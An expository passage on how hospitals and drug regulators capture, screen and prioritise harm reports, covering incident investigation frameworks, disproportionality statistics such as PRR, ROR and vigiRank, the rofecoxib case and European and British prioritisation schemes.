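In this sample, hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than ones that caused temporary harm. This is a problem for any rule based on severity, because a hospital could apply its harm grades correctly to every report in its system and still miss about half of its most serious harm.

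Hospitals often did not investigate the events they captured. Of the 48 captured events about which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Hospitals captured 35 of every 100 harm events, so if those proportions held for all captured events, they investigated about 12 and made improvements after about 8. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that most of the harm events that led to no improvement were never investigated.

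Legal duties did not fix the problem either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body. Hospitals reported only 5. Drug companies are also legally required to report, yet they meet their 15-day deadline about 97% of the time. They have a regulator that tracks every late report and staff whose whole job is to file reports, whereas hospital staff have to recognise the event and classify it under rules that vary by state, all between patients.

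There has been some progress since the inspector general's 2012 report, which, according to TechTarget, found that hospitals missed 86% of events. Further improvement may be slow, though. One of the 2025 report's four recommendations was closed that November without being carried out. In 2026, the inspector general's website still listed the other three as open and unimplemented. These cover shared definitions of harm and help for hospitals with weak reporting systems.

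### England's move from thresholds to plans

England has gone furthest in giving up harm as the trigger for an investigation. Under its Serious Incident Framework of 2015, National Health Service (NHS) organisations had to investigate every serious incident, normally within 60 working days. In practice the degree of harm usually decided whether an incident counted as serious, although the definition also mentioned the potential for learning. Hospitals investigated many similar falls and pressure ulcers one after another, often reaching similar conclusions.

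This kind of threshold also gives staff a reason to choose a lower grade. A company loses nothing by calling a drug reaction serious, but a ward manager who chose "severe" could expect months of extra work. Similar rules can therefore put too many reports in a category in one setting and too few in another, depending on who has to do the work that follows.

NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 and expected organisations to adopt it by autumn 2023. The framework has no general category of serious incident. Each organisation reviews its incident reports, complaints, legal claims and other evidence, consults staff and patients, and writes a plan setting out which problems it will study and how. Options include a full investigation, a short staff meeting soon after an event, and a review of many similar cases together.

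Suppose a hospital records 400 falls a year and already has a programme to prevent them. Under the old framework, a fall that broke a patient's hip would probably have led to a full investigation. Under a plan, the hospital can check that staff followed the programme, support the patient and her family, and have its investigators look instead at five unexplained delays in scan results, none of which harmed anyone.

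Organisations must still investigate deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care, and "never events", which are nationally listed incidents that existing safeguards should have prevented. Harm grades also still affect the legal duty to tell patients when something has gone wrong.

The plans make better use of near misses than any threshold based on actual harm, and they are better suited to the number of reports. By 2020, NHS staff were sending the national database more than two million incident reports a year, about seven in ten of which involved no harm. No team of investigators could examine every report, and a rule that selected only harmful incidents would have ignored most of the information.

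This approach makes the result harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can establish whether a hospital investigated every severe incident within 60 days much more easily than whether it chose the right five problems. The plan might look the same whether the hospital left out a topic because it is well understood or because it is embarrassing. Families may also find it hard to accept that a hospital can skip a full investigation of a severe injury if it has studied similar ones before.

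There is also no good evidence yet that the new framework makes care safer. NHS England tried it with early adopters before the national launch, but a trial like that mainly shows whether staff can operate the process. National counts of harm can't show whether care became safer, because the NHS replaced its reporting database with a new one, Learn from Patient Safety Events, during the same years.

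A plan also has the same gaps as the records it is based on. If English hospitals miss as much harm as American ones, a plan based mostly on incident reports will be weighted towards the problems that staff already notice. Complaints, claims and reviews of patients' notes can fill some of the gaps. In the American study, hospitals had found 54% of the events they captured by reviewing medical records, more than by any other method. An organisation could also investigate a few randomly chosen events from outside its plan each year, to see what the plan had missed.

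## Statistical screening of drug reaction reports

Seriousness rules sort reports one at a time and still leave European regulators with more than a million serious reports a year. To find patterns among them, regulators use software that counts how often each drug and each reaction appear together and flags the pairs that appear more often than expected.

Deciding how many reports to expect is hard because the database has no exposure figures, so the software compares reports with other reports. Specialists call it disproportionality when a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others, for example 1.2% against 0.3%. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the method assumes that the other reports cover a diverse mix of medicines, most of them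 unrelated to the reaction. If so, those reports show how often the reaction turns up in patients whichever medicine they take.

### One table and three measures

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them concern the drug of interest.

| | With the reaction | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 12 | b = 988 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 98,700 | 99,000 |
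| Whole database | 312 | 99,688 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of the drug's reports by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 1.2% ÷ 0.303% ≈ 3.96

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, meaning reports with the reaction divided by reports without it:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 ÷ 988) ÷ (300 ÷ 98,700) ≈ 4.00

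These two are always close when the reaction appears in only a small share of reports.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's (WHO) database of drug reactions, uses a statistic called the Information Component (IC). Its starting point is the number of reports that would mention both the drug and the reaction if the two were unrelated. If the reaction appears in 312 of every 100,000 reports overall, the expected number in 1,000 reports about the drug is 3.12.

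IC = log2[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)] = log2(12.5 ÷ 3.62) ≈ 1.79

An IC of 0 means that the number of reports is as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. An IC of 1.79 therefore means about three and a half times the expected number.

### What a ratio of four means

The reaction makes up about four times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. This does not mean that the drug makes the reaction four times as likely, because the table does not include how many people took the drug. The 12 reports could come from 5,000 users or from 5 million. The table also does not show whether the drug caused the reaction in any of the 12 cases.

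The ratio depends on the drug's other side effects. If the drug also caused nausea and people sent in 3,000 reports about that, the reaction would appear in 12 of 4,000 reports, or 0.3%, and the PRR would drop to 0.99. The software would no longer flag the reaction, even though it would be as common among users as before.

The European Medicines Agency's guideline cites evidence that these ratios correlate with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by members of the Italian chapter of the International Society of Pharmacovigilance, describes the correlation as weak. The reviewers object to the many published studies that present the ratios as risks or use them to rank drugs by safety. Both positions are reasonable, because a weak correlation across thousands of pairs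 is enough to justify reading the reports behind high ratios first, but not to estimate how likely a patient is to be harmed.

### Small numbers

Ratios based on a few reports are unstable, so analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data. In the example, the interval for the ROR runs from 2.2 to 7.1. A drug with 3 reports of the reaction among 250 would also have an ROR of 4.00, but its interval would run from 1.3 to 12.5.

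Analysts usually look at the lower end of the interval, which falls as the number of reports shrinks. One common rule flags a pair if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports. Another requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance. The drug with 1,000 reports passes both rules easily. The one with 250 passes the first but narrowly fails the second, because its chi-square value is 3.97.

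Shrinkage also limits the effect of small counts, by pulling a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence behind it. The IC does this by adding 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. In every row below, the drug has 20 times as many reports as expected.

| Observed | Expected | IC | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.77 | 13.7 |
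| 200 | 10 | 4.26 | 19.1 |

A single report barely raises the score because it could be a coincidence or a coding mistake, while a pair with 200 reports keeps nearly its full ratio. Analysts also calculate an interval for the IC and usually flag a pair if the lower end is above 0. In the worked example, the lower end is a little over 0.8.

The FDA has long used a more elaborate form of shrinkage, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker. For every drug-reaction pair in the database, it divides the observed number of reports by the expected number, which it calculates within groups of similar patients. It then estimates how these ratios are spread across the whole database and uses that spread as its starting assumption about each pair. This pulls the ratio for a pair with two reports close to the typical value, but barely changes the ratio for a pair with hundreds. The data determine how strong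 the pull is, whereas the IC adds the same half report in every case.

The result is the Empirical Bayes Geometric Mean (EBGM). Analysts usually flag a pair if EB05, the lower end of its 90% interval, is at least 2. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that people report the pair at least twice as often as expected.

Shrinkage can hide a genuine new reaction when there are only two or three reports of it. This is one reason regulators review designated medical events regardless of the statistical results.

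### The European thresholds

*Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) compared 15 combinations of measures and thresholds and found none that did best on both recall and precision. Changing the thresholds made more difference than changing the measure, and the ROR could approximate all the other measures with suitable thresholds. The European Medicines Agency uses the ROR, which is easy to calculate and explain.

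Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non‑Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, set out the agency's rule. The software calculates the ROR separately for Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and the rest of the world. It flags a pair if all of these conditions hold in at least one region:

- The lower end of the 95% interval is above 1.
- There are at least five cases, or three if the substance is in a medicine under additional monitoring, which often means a new one.
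- The reaction is on the list of important medical events.

Regulators call a flagged pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting". The name is unfortunate, because the pair becomes a signal in the usual sense only if an assessor finds that it deserves investigation. The European Medicines Agency began replacing its analysis software in December 2025, but the agency does not mention new thresholds in its account of the change.

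Screening each region separately makes it less likely that one country's reporting habits distort the results for everyone. But if the minimum count has to be reached within a single region, as the wording implies, the screening could miss a reaction to an established drug that had 12 cases split four, three, two, two and one across the five regions.

### How often screening comes first

The best way to test whether screening is worthwhile is to run it on old data and see if it would have outperformed the other methods. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) did this for 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. In that period, regulators added 405 important reactions to the official product information. The researchers applied a simple rule that required at least three reports and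 a PRR confidence interval with a lower end above 1.

| When screening flagged the reaction | Share of the 405 |
|---|---|
| Before other methods had raised it | 53.6% |
| After other methods had raised it | 19.6% |
| Not during the study period | 26.9% |

Where screening came first, it was ahead by an average of 2.45 years. It required assessing 1,561 flagged pairs, or 7.2 for each reaction it would have caught early, which is little work for two years' warning of a serious reaction.

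However, the lead is probably an upper limit, because it is measured from the date of the flag, and an assessor who opened three reports with little detail in 2004 might well have waited for more. Screening also flagged nearly half the reactions late or not at all. The researchers could explain most of these failures, but 77 had no clear explanation. They concluded that regulators should add screening to their established methods rather than replace them.

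Regulators can reduce the workload by requiring more reports or a higher ratio. In a test on EudraVigilance, raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 25% of the false positives but lost 12% of the reactions that screening had caught early. Raising the required ratio reduced recall more. A drug that raises a risk only modestly can still reach five reports but, as the agency's guideline explains, may never reach a high ratio, however many reports arrive.

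Candore and colleagues' later figures, for medicines authorised centrally by the EU, suggest an even better bargain.

| | At least 3 cases | At least 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs | 46,309 | 30,483 |
| Already listed as reactions | 4,577 | 4,143 |
| Not listed | 41,732 | 26,340 |
| Recall | 12.3% | 11.2% |
| Precision | 9.9% | 13.6% |

The higher minimum removed 37% of the unlisted pairs and 9% of the listed ones. The agency still uses the lower minimum for medicines under additional monitoring. This makes sense because precision falls the longer a drug has been on sale, so extra flags are most likely to be worth reading when the drug is new.

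Recall was only 11% largely because 81% of the listed reactions had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, perhaps often because companies had already found them in trials. Of the reactions that had been reported, screening flagged nearly six in ten. Candore's 2016 test gave recalls of 40.6% and 35.6% for the same two minimums. As the European Medicines Agency points out, such figures depend on the reference list and the date, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods within one test.

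A deeper problem with precision is that these tests count a flagged pair as a false positive if the reaction is not on the list, although the purpose of screening is to find unlisted reactions. To check whether unlisted pairs might be real, two experienced assessors independently reviewed 40 with high ratios and found nothing worth pursuing. This is reassuring, but 40 is a small sample. If one in a hundred of the 26,340 unlisted pairs were real, there would be more than 260 undiscovered reactions.

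Many flags come from volume alone. Adding non-serious reports to the calculation raised the number of flagged drug-reaction pairs by 5.5%. Using artificial reports instead, with the same drugs and reactions combined at random, still raised it by 4.4%. But unlike the artificial reports, the real ones slightly improved recall without reducing precision.

Most flagged pairs never get a detailed review. In 2025, the European Medicines AgencyQclosely examined 1,201 potential signals, of which 68% came from screening EudraVigilance and 27% from the scientific literature. Staff closed 74% of the total.

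### Masking

A large number of reports about one product can hide a problem with another, which specialists call masking. Suppose lawsuits over a different drug bring 900 more reports of the reaction in the worked example. The reaction now appears in 1,200 of the 99,900 reports for all other drugs, up from 300, which is 1.2%. It still appears in 12 of the 1,000 reports for the drug of interest, also 1.2%, so that drug's PRR falls from 3.96 to 1.00.

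The example needed only 900 extra reports because the reaction was rare in the database. This fits the view in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. The study compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with one another, and methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports. A repeat analysis used all children's reports as the comparison to check whether methylphenidate was masking its own reactions. The drug still had no strong flags, so masking did not explain the lack of them.

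Disproportionality was harder to interpret for the Covid-19 vaccines. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* describes an investigation into whether AstraZeneca's vaccine could cause corneal graft rejection. Rejection was not reported disproportionately often for the vaccine, but nobody had experience of using the method during mass vaccination, when reports about new products could shift the proportions for the entire database. The European agency's experts have since assessed whether Covid-19 reports were hiding other signals, an effect called masking, but the agency's annual report does not give the result.

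A simple precaution is to exclude the suspected flood of reports and recalculate. The European agency excludes reports from lawsuits when it calculates the ROR, but its assessors can still read them when they evaluate a signal.

### Publicity, illness and duplicates

Publicity inflates report counts but does not always inflate the PRR. If news coverage doubles every kind of report about the drug in the example, there will be 24 reports of the reaction among 2,000, and the PRR will stay at 3.96. If the coverage concerns the reaction itself and adds only 12 more reports of it, the PRR will rise to 7.8.

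Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about related drugs. After cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could destroy muscle tissue, was withdrawn, reports of the same reaction to other statins increased. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists this as an example of bias, but adds that, according to recent studies, publicity matters less for signal detection than people used to think. Analysts can compare the ratio before and after the news, which at least shows whether there was already a flag before the publicity.

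Errors caused by the illness a drug treats are harder to remove. People with diabetes have more kidney failure than other people, so kidney failure will make up a large share of the reports about a diabetes drug even if the drug is harmless to the kidneys. One remedy is to compare the drug only with other drugs for the same illness. If the reaction in the worked example appears in 90 of 7,500 reports about those other drugs, that is 1.2%, the same share as for the drug itself, and the disproportionality disappears.

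*Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* examines this kind of comparison within a therapeutic area, and notes that in some earlier work, restricting the comparison led analysts to miss more real reactions. This can happen because drugs for the same illness often work in the same way, so if all of them damage the kidneys, none will stand out.

Duplicate reports inflate the apparent evidence against a drug. If three reports of the same case go unnoticed, one patient is enough to reach the minimum of three. Suppose the 12 reports in the example described only four patients, each reported three times. Without the duplicates, the PRR would be 1.3 instead of 3.96, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.6, and no rule would flag it. The interval calculated with the duplicates doesn't reveal the problem, because the formula treats every report as independent. The European agency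 assessed 202,820 suspected pairs of duplicates in 2025, with the help of matching software.

Disproportionality also gives a two-line report as much weight as a careful one. Some ranking methods, such as vigiRank, take the quality of the reports into account as well.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. It came on the market in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

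Screening would have detected rofecoxib's heart attack risk too late to help. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) retrospectively calculated EB05 for rofecoxib and heart attacks in each quarter from the WHO's database. It passed the threshold of 2 only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal, and rose to 48 in 2006. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public.

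Event dates in such databases are rough. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that the dates in American reports cluster on the first day of each month, and especially of each year, presumably because people enter that day when they have forgotten the actual date. But rounding to the first of January cannot explain a rise that came years after the events.

The study probably overstates how poorly the database detected the problem. The researchers searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two narrower terms, but not for plain "myocardial infarction", which many reporters would have used. This may be why they found no reports before the end of 2003. A broader search might have crossed the threshold earlier.

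Even so, a common illness is hard to detect this way. The following numbers are invented, for a drug with a million users.

| | Heart attack | Liver failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that would have happened anyway | 10,000 | 10 |
| Extra cases caused by the drug | 3,000 | 90 |
| All cases compared with those expected anyway | 1.3 times | 10 times |

The drug causes 33 times as many heart attacks as liver failures, but the liver failures are far easier to notice. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack can explain it by age, smoking or high blood pressure, and is unlikely to report the painkiller. On the day of the withdrawal, Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that identifying the drug-related cases of an illness that occurs millions of times a year was "almost impossible", according to the Pink Sheet (2004).

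Trials do not depend on a doctor's suspicion, because researchers assign patients to treatments at random and count heart attacks in every group. In the VIGOR trial, whose results went to the FDA in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. This fivefold difference also shows that an EB05 of 48 is not a measure of risk.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The naproxen explanation prevailed at first. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told the Senate that a 2002 study found twice the risk of heart attack with high doses of rofecoxib, and that another study found naproxen made no difference. The FDA changed the label in 2002, but Graham said this did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

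The APPROVe trial, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel, compared it with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the higher risk of heart attack and stroke after 18 months of treatment. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) put the excess at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of cardiovascular disease. They multiply this by the number of users to get a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This figure is very uncertain because many people must have taken the drug for much less time than the trial's patients.

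Ordinary health records might have revealed the risk earlier than APPROVe did. Patadia and colleagues found a raised risk in European records from the third quarter of 2000, although their method did not adjust for differences between users and non-users, and getting access to the data could have taken up to a year. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records to compare each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use. In this comparison, the risk became visible two years after launch. A comparison between patients took three years and estimated a much smaller increase in risk over the whole period, 18% instead of 83%.

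The earlier and larger result may be partly due to the growing use of rofecoxib in those years. Patients were more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not it did any harm. The researchers also knew which drug and illnesses to look for. In 2001 someone would have had to choose that combination from thousands, although VIGOR had already given them a reason to.

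## Ranking possible drug risks and deciding which to act on

Screening flags more pairs of drugs and reactions than assessors can investigate in depth, and many of the reactions are already known. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) used the proportional reporting ratio to screen reports from 1996 to 1998 and flagged 481 pairs. On closer examination, 70% were known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness. The other 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation.

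The ratio measures only how unusual the reporting is, so it is not enough on its own to decide which of the 80 to examine first. A weak suspicion of liver failure may deserve attention before a strong suspicion of itching.

### What reviewers look for

Păcurariu (2018), in *The Role of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 11 papers on how to set these priorities and found 48 different criteria.

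| Kind of criterion | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | 30 | Disproportionality, well-completed reports, support from other data |
| Public health impact | 9 | Seriousness, number of people exposed, scope for prevention |
| Public concern | 7 | Media attention, parliamentary questions |
| Novelty | 2 | Reaction missing from the product information, drug new to the market |

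Criteria about evidence and novelty help to predict whether a suspected risk is real, while the others mostly concern how much it would matter if it were. Researchers had tested only 15 of the 48 criteria for predictive value, and found it in 11. Those 11 included disproportionality, a rapid rise in reports, reports from several countries, well-completed reports, seriousness and both novelty criteria.

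The number of reports and the reporter's qualifications both failed the test. More surprisingly, so did two facts that doctors tend to find persuasive: that the patient recovered after stopping the drug, and that the reaction came back when the patient took it again. The data may be at fault, because a statistical test uses only a coded field that someone may have filled in carelessly, whereas a doctor who reads the narrative can judge whether the recovery had anything to do with the drug.

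Completeness is also an odd predictor, since a complete report can point away from the drug as easily as towards it. Păcurariu suggests that people fill in reports more fully when they are convinced the drug is to blame, or that assessors can reach a verdict only when a report has enough detail. If the second explanation is right, completeness partly predicts which reactions assessors can confirm rather than which are real.

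Some researchers also use pharmacological knowledge. Salvo, Raschi and colleagues (2014), in *Pharmacological prioritisation of signals of disproportionate reporting*, compared each drug with others of the same type. In reports of drug-induced movement disorders, metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, stood out from similar drugs.

Impact is hard to define. A draft FDA guidance from 2012 combined the seriousness of the harm, the number of people exposed and the suspected frequency of the reaction. Suppose that a reaction affects 1 in 100,000 of the million people who take one drug, and 1 in 100 of the thousand people who take another. Each drug harms ten people, so the two rank equally by total harm. The second ranks higher by individual risk, because each of its users is a thousand times more likely to be harmed.

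*Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* also lists preventability and patient vulnerability as possible criteria. Preventability makes sense because a regulator can do more about a reaction that a blood test would catch early. But Păcurariu found only two papers that mentioned preventability, and neither explained how to measure it.

Public concern can affect patients' health, because people who misunderstand a risk may refuse a vaccine or abruptly stop taking a medicine they need.

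The usual way to combine such criteria is to add up points. *A model for decision support in signal triage* describes such a model, which gives medical impact 50% of the weight, strength of evidence 40% and novelty 10%. The model agreed only moderately with expert judgement. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* awards up to ten points for the number of reports, the strength of the statistical association, the share of fatal cases, presence on a European list of important events, and plausibility.

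Adding up scores for different criteria lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, so a well-proven trivial reaction can tie with a deadly one for which there is almost no evidence. Multiplying the probability that the drug is responsible by the harm it would cause if it were avoids this, but reports rarely provide a believable probability.

### How vigiRank orders the pairs

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's vigiRank deals only with strength of evidence. It scores each pair on five features:

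- **Disproportionality:** in the whole database or in part of it, such as one age group.
- **Informative reports:** how many reports score at least 0.9 out of 1 for completeness.
- **Recent reports:** how many arrived in the last three years.
- **Narratives:** how many reports include a free-text account.
- **Geographic spread:** in how many countries the pair has more reports than expected.

The weights come from logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of features that best separates two groups. One group consisted of 264 pairs that the European Medicines Agency had investigated as signals in the past. The other was about 20 times as large and consisted of randomly chosen pairs with no similar reaction in the product information. The model converts the features into a total and the total into a probability:

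total = −3.45 + contributions of the five features

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Each extra report or country adds less than the one before, so a pair cannot reach the top merely by having hundreds of reports.

Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, give a fictional example with eight reports. Three are informative, three are recent and three have narratives. The pair is disproportionally reported, and four countries have more reports than expected. Together these features contribute 2.00:

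total = −3.45 + 2.00 = −1.45

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.45) = 1 ÷ 5.26 = 0.19

The lowest possible score is 0.011 and the highest is 0.34. A pair with only disproportionality scores 0.023. When these scores are converted back into totals, disproportionality accounts for only about a fifth of the difference between the lowest and highest. A pair without it could in principle still score about 0.20, slightly more than the pair in the example. Two of the old signals that the Uppsala team used to build the model ranked high without any disproportionality. Both involved clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots.

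A score of 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance that the drug causes the reaction, because the developers chose how many random pairs to include for each past signal, and a different number would have changed all the scores. This does little harm as long as staff use the scores only to decide the order of work.

A more serious worry is that vigiRank ranks well-documented reactions higher. A drug used mainly in countries that send short reports without narratives will tend to rank low, however dangerous it is.

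### Six signals from 194 pairs

The centre tested vigiRank in May 2014. It scored pairs of a new drug and a reaction on its list of critical terms. Each pair had at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. Staff reviewed the pairs in order, starting with the highest score. They set aside pairs with too little evidence and those whose reaction was already in the product information, and sent the most promising to clinical experts. A pair became a signal if the experts decided to send a formal written notice to the countries in the WHO's monitoring programme.

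Caster and colleagues compared the results with those for similar pairs from 2009 to 2013. In those years, staff assessed a pair when the lower end of the interval for its Information Component first rose above 0.

| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 (9.3%) | 215 (14%) |
| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
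| First assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |
| In-depth assessments per signal | 3 | 11 |

The saving is largest in the in-depth assessments, which take the most work. But with only six signals, the difference only just passed the conventional test for statistical significance, and would have failed it if the experts had rejected one of the six.

The comparison group also has problems. By 2014 a larger and more varied group of staff made the first assessments, working in short, intense periods, and some of the doctors who approved cases for in-depth assessment had changed. Caster and colleagues argue that these changes would mainly affect which pairs went to the experts, not what the experts decided. That is only partly reassuring, because a pair had to reach the experts to become a signal.

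The two methods also selected pairs differently. Under the old method, staff assessed pairs as they crossed a threshold, whether narrowly or by a wide margin. Under vigiRank, they assessed the highest-ranked pairs, down to a score of 0.061. Assessing only the top of any reasonable ranking should raise precision, so the researchers concede that this could explain part of the gain. A fairer test would have compared the top 194 pairs by vigiRank with the top 194 by Information Component.

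An earlier test on the old European signals avoided this problem and found a smaller advantage. vigiRank ranked a real signal above a random pair 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the Information Component and 70.7% for a plain count of reports. These results suggest that vigiRank is better than disproportionality alone, but probably not by the factor of 2.5 in the 2014 results.

Neither test shows how many dangerous reactions the centre misses. Nobody assessed a sample of the low-ranked pairs in 2014, so the recall is unknown. The outcome measured was also an expert decision rather than proof of harm. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals* describes the centre's signals as suspicions that vary in likelihood and usually need further investigation, and it leaves any action to national regulators.

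Caster and colleagues, who worked at the centre that developed vigiRank, asked for independent verification. Later evaluations are hard to find. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *vigiMethods* says the method has been used successfully since 2014 but gives no new figures.

### Scores with deadlines in the United Kingdom

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has used two scoring systems at different stages. The first, impact analysis, dates from 2005 and sorts drug-event pairs soon after screening. It scores evidence and public health impact separately. The evidence score combines disproportionality, the quality of the reports and biological plausibility. The public health score combines the number of reports, their seriousness and the reporting rate. Each score runs from 1 to 100, and dividing each at 10 gives four categories.

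In a 26-week pilot, staff applied impact analysis to 86 pairs. They classed 5% as high priority, 14% as needing more information, 31% as low priority and 50% as needing no action. These categories matched the judgement of the agency's weekly meeting for 59% of the pairs. Scientists who scored the same pairs separately agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

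*Development of a Novel Regulatory Pharmacovigilance Prioritisation System* (Seabroke, Wise and Waller, 2013) describes the second system, which the agency applies to issues that have passed the first stage or come from other sources, such as a clinical study. Assessors answer 16 yes-or-no questions, and each "yes" adds a fixed number of points.

| Category | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
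| Public health | More than 100,000 British patients a year, or a new drug likely to spread fast (3); reaction in at least 1 in 1,000 users (2); grave consequences (4); more than 20 British cases or three deaths reported (1) | 10 |
| Strength of evidence | Very high disproportionality or a relative risk above 3 (2); more than one source of data (4); a randomised trial or meta-analysis (4); biological plausibility (2) | 12 |
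| Regulatory obligations | Concern from a minister or the health department (1); parliamentary questions (1); the UK leads the drug's supervision in the EU (3); a relevant application from the company (2) | 7 |
| Public perceptions | Media attention (3); two or more features likely to cause anxiety, such as danger to children or a risk of cancer (4); misperceptions that could cause harm (1); other public concern (3) | 11 |

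The total sets the deadline for action. Issues with up to 5 points have standard priority and a deadline of 12 months. The deadline is six months for 6 to 13 points and three months for 14 or more. The agency's published example, a possible link between the drug finasteride and breast cancer in men, had a six-month deadline. Assessors halve the total if the reaction is already known and the action is unlikely to change what doctors prescribe, as when a generic medicine's leaflet must be updated to match the original brand's. Without this rule, routine paperwork would rank high because the evidence for known reactions is strong.

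Public perceptions can add more points to an issue's score than public health. For example, an issue scores 13 points if the drug is widely used (3), the consequences may be grave (4), and a randomised trial (4) and a plausible mechanism (2) support the link. The deadline is then six months. News coverage of the drug would raise the total to 16 and shorten the deadline to three months, although the danger is the same. An issue with all 11 points for public perceptions and none for evidence would also get six months.

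Several features that cause anxiety, such as a high death rate or a lack of precautions patients could take, are also good reasons to act quickly. The meeting can overrule the score. Still, a danger that journalists have not noticed may have to wait longer.

The agency designed the weights to reproduce its own experts' judgments. An early version gave more weight to public health and regulatory obligations, but its results matched the meeting's priorities poorly, so the developers adjusted the points to improve the match. They then tried the new version on 73 issues, with those at the meeting choosing a priority for each before learning the score. The two priorities matched on 60.3% of the issues, compared with about 46% expected by chance. The score placed five issues in the top priority class, while those at the meeting placed only one there, which was not among the five.

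In the first year of routine use, agreement between the score and the meeting's decisions rose to 82.8% of 128 issues. However, people at the meeting now saw the score before deciding, and Seabroke and colleagues acknowledge that people accept an opinion they are shown more readily than they change one they have already given. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that the score improved.

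Both tests measured agreement with the experts. They did not measure whether the right issues came first or whether the agency met its deadlines. The system's clearest benefit is a written record of why the agency gave an issue six months instead of three. Păcurariu's review described the system as being in routine use, but some of its questions must have changed since then, because the UK has left the EU and can no longer lead a drug's supervision there.

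### What the European committee decided in 2025

In the EU, staff at the European Medicines Agency review potential signals of risk from centrally authorised medicines and validate those with enough evidence of something new. National regulators do the same for most other medicines. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* explains that a designated member of the EU's safety committee or a lead country then has to confirm the signal before the full committee decides whether and how to investigate it. The committee considers the strength of the evidence and the possible effect on patients and public health. It sometimes prioritises a signal likely to attract media attention so that it can announce the result early.

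| 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received about marketed medicines | 1,765,581 |
| Potential signals the agency reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| – closed without validation | 894 |
| – kept under observation | 99 |
| – still under review | 175 |
| – passed to the committee and assessed | 33 |
| Signals from member states that the committee assessed | 27 |
| All signals the committee assessed | 60 |
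| – change to the product information recommended | 26 |
| – routine monitoring considered sufficient | 12 |
| – assessment unfinished at the end of the year | 21 |
| – formal EU review of the medicine | 1 |

The formal review concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes, after elderly people needed hospital treatment following vaccination. One of the 26 changes to product information was for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. The committee also had a letter about it sent to health professionals. Another change was for afatinib, a cancer drug that can make eyelashes grow. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the system prevents.

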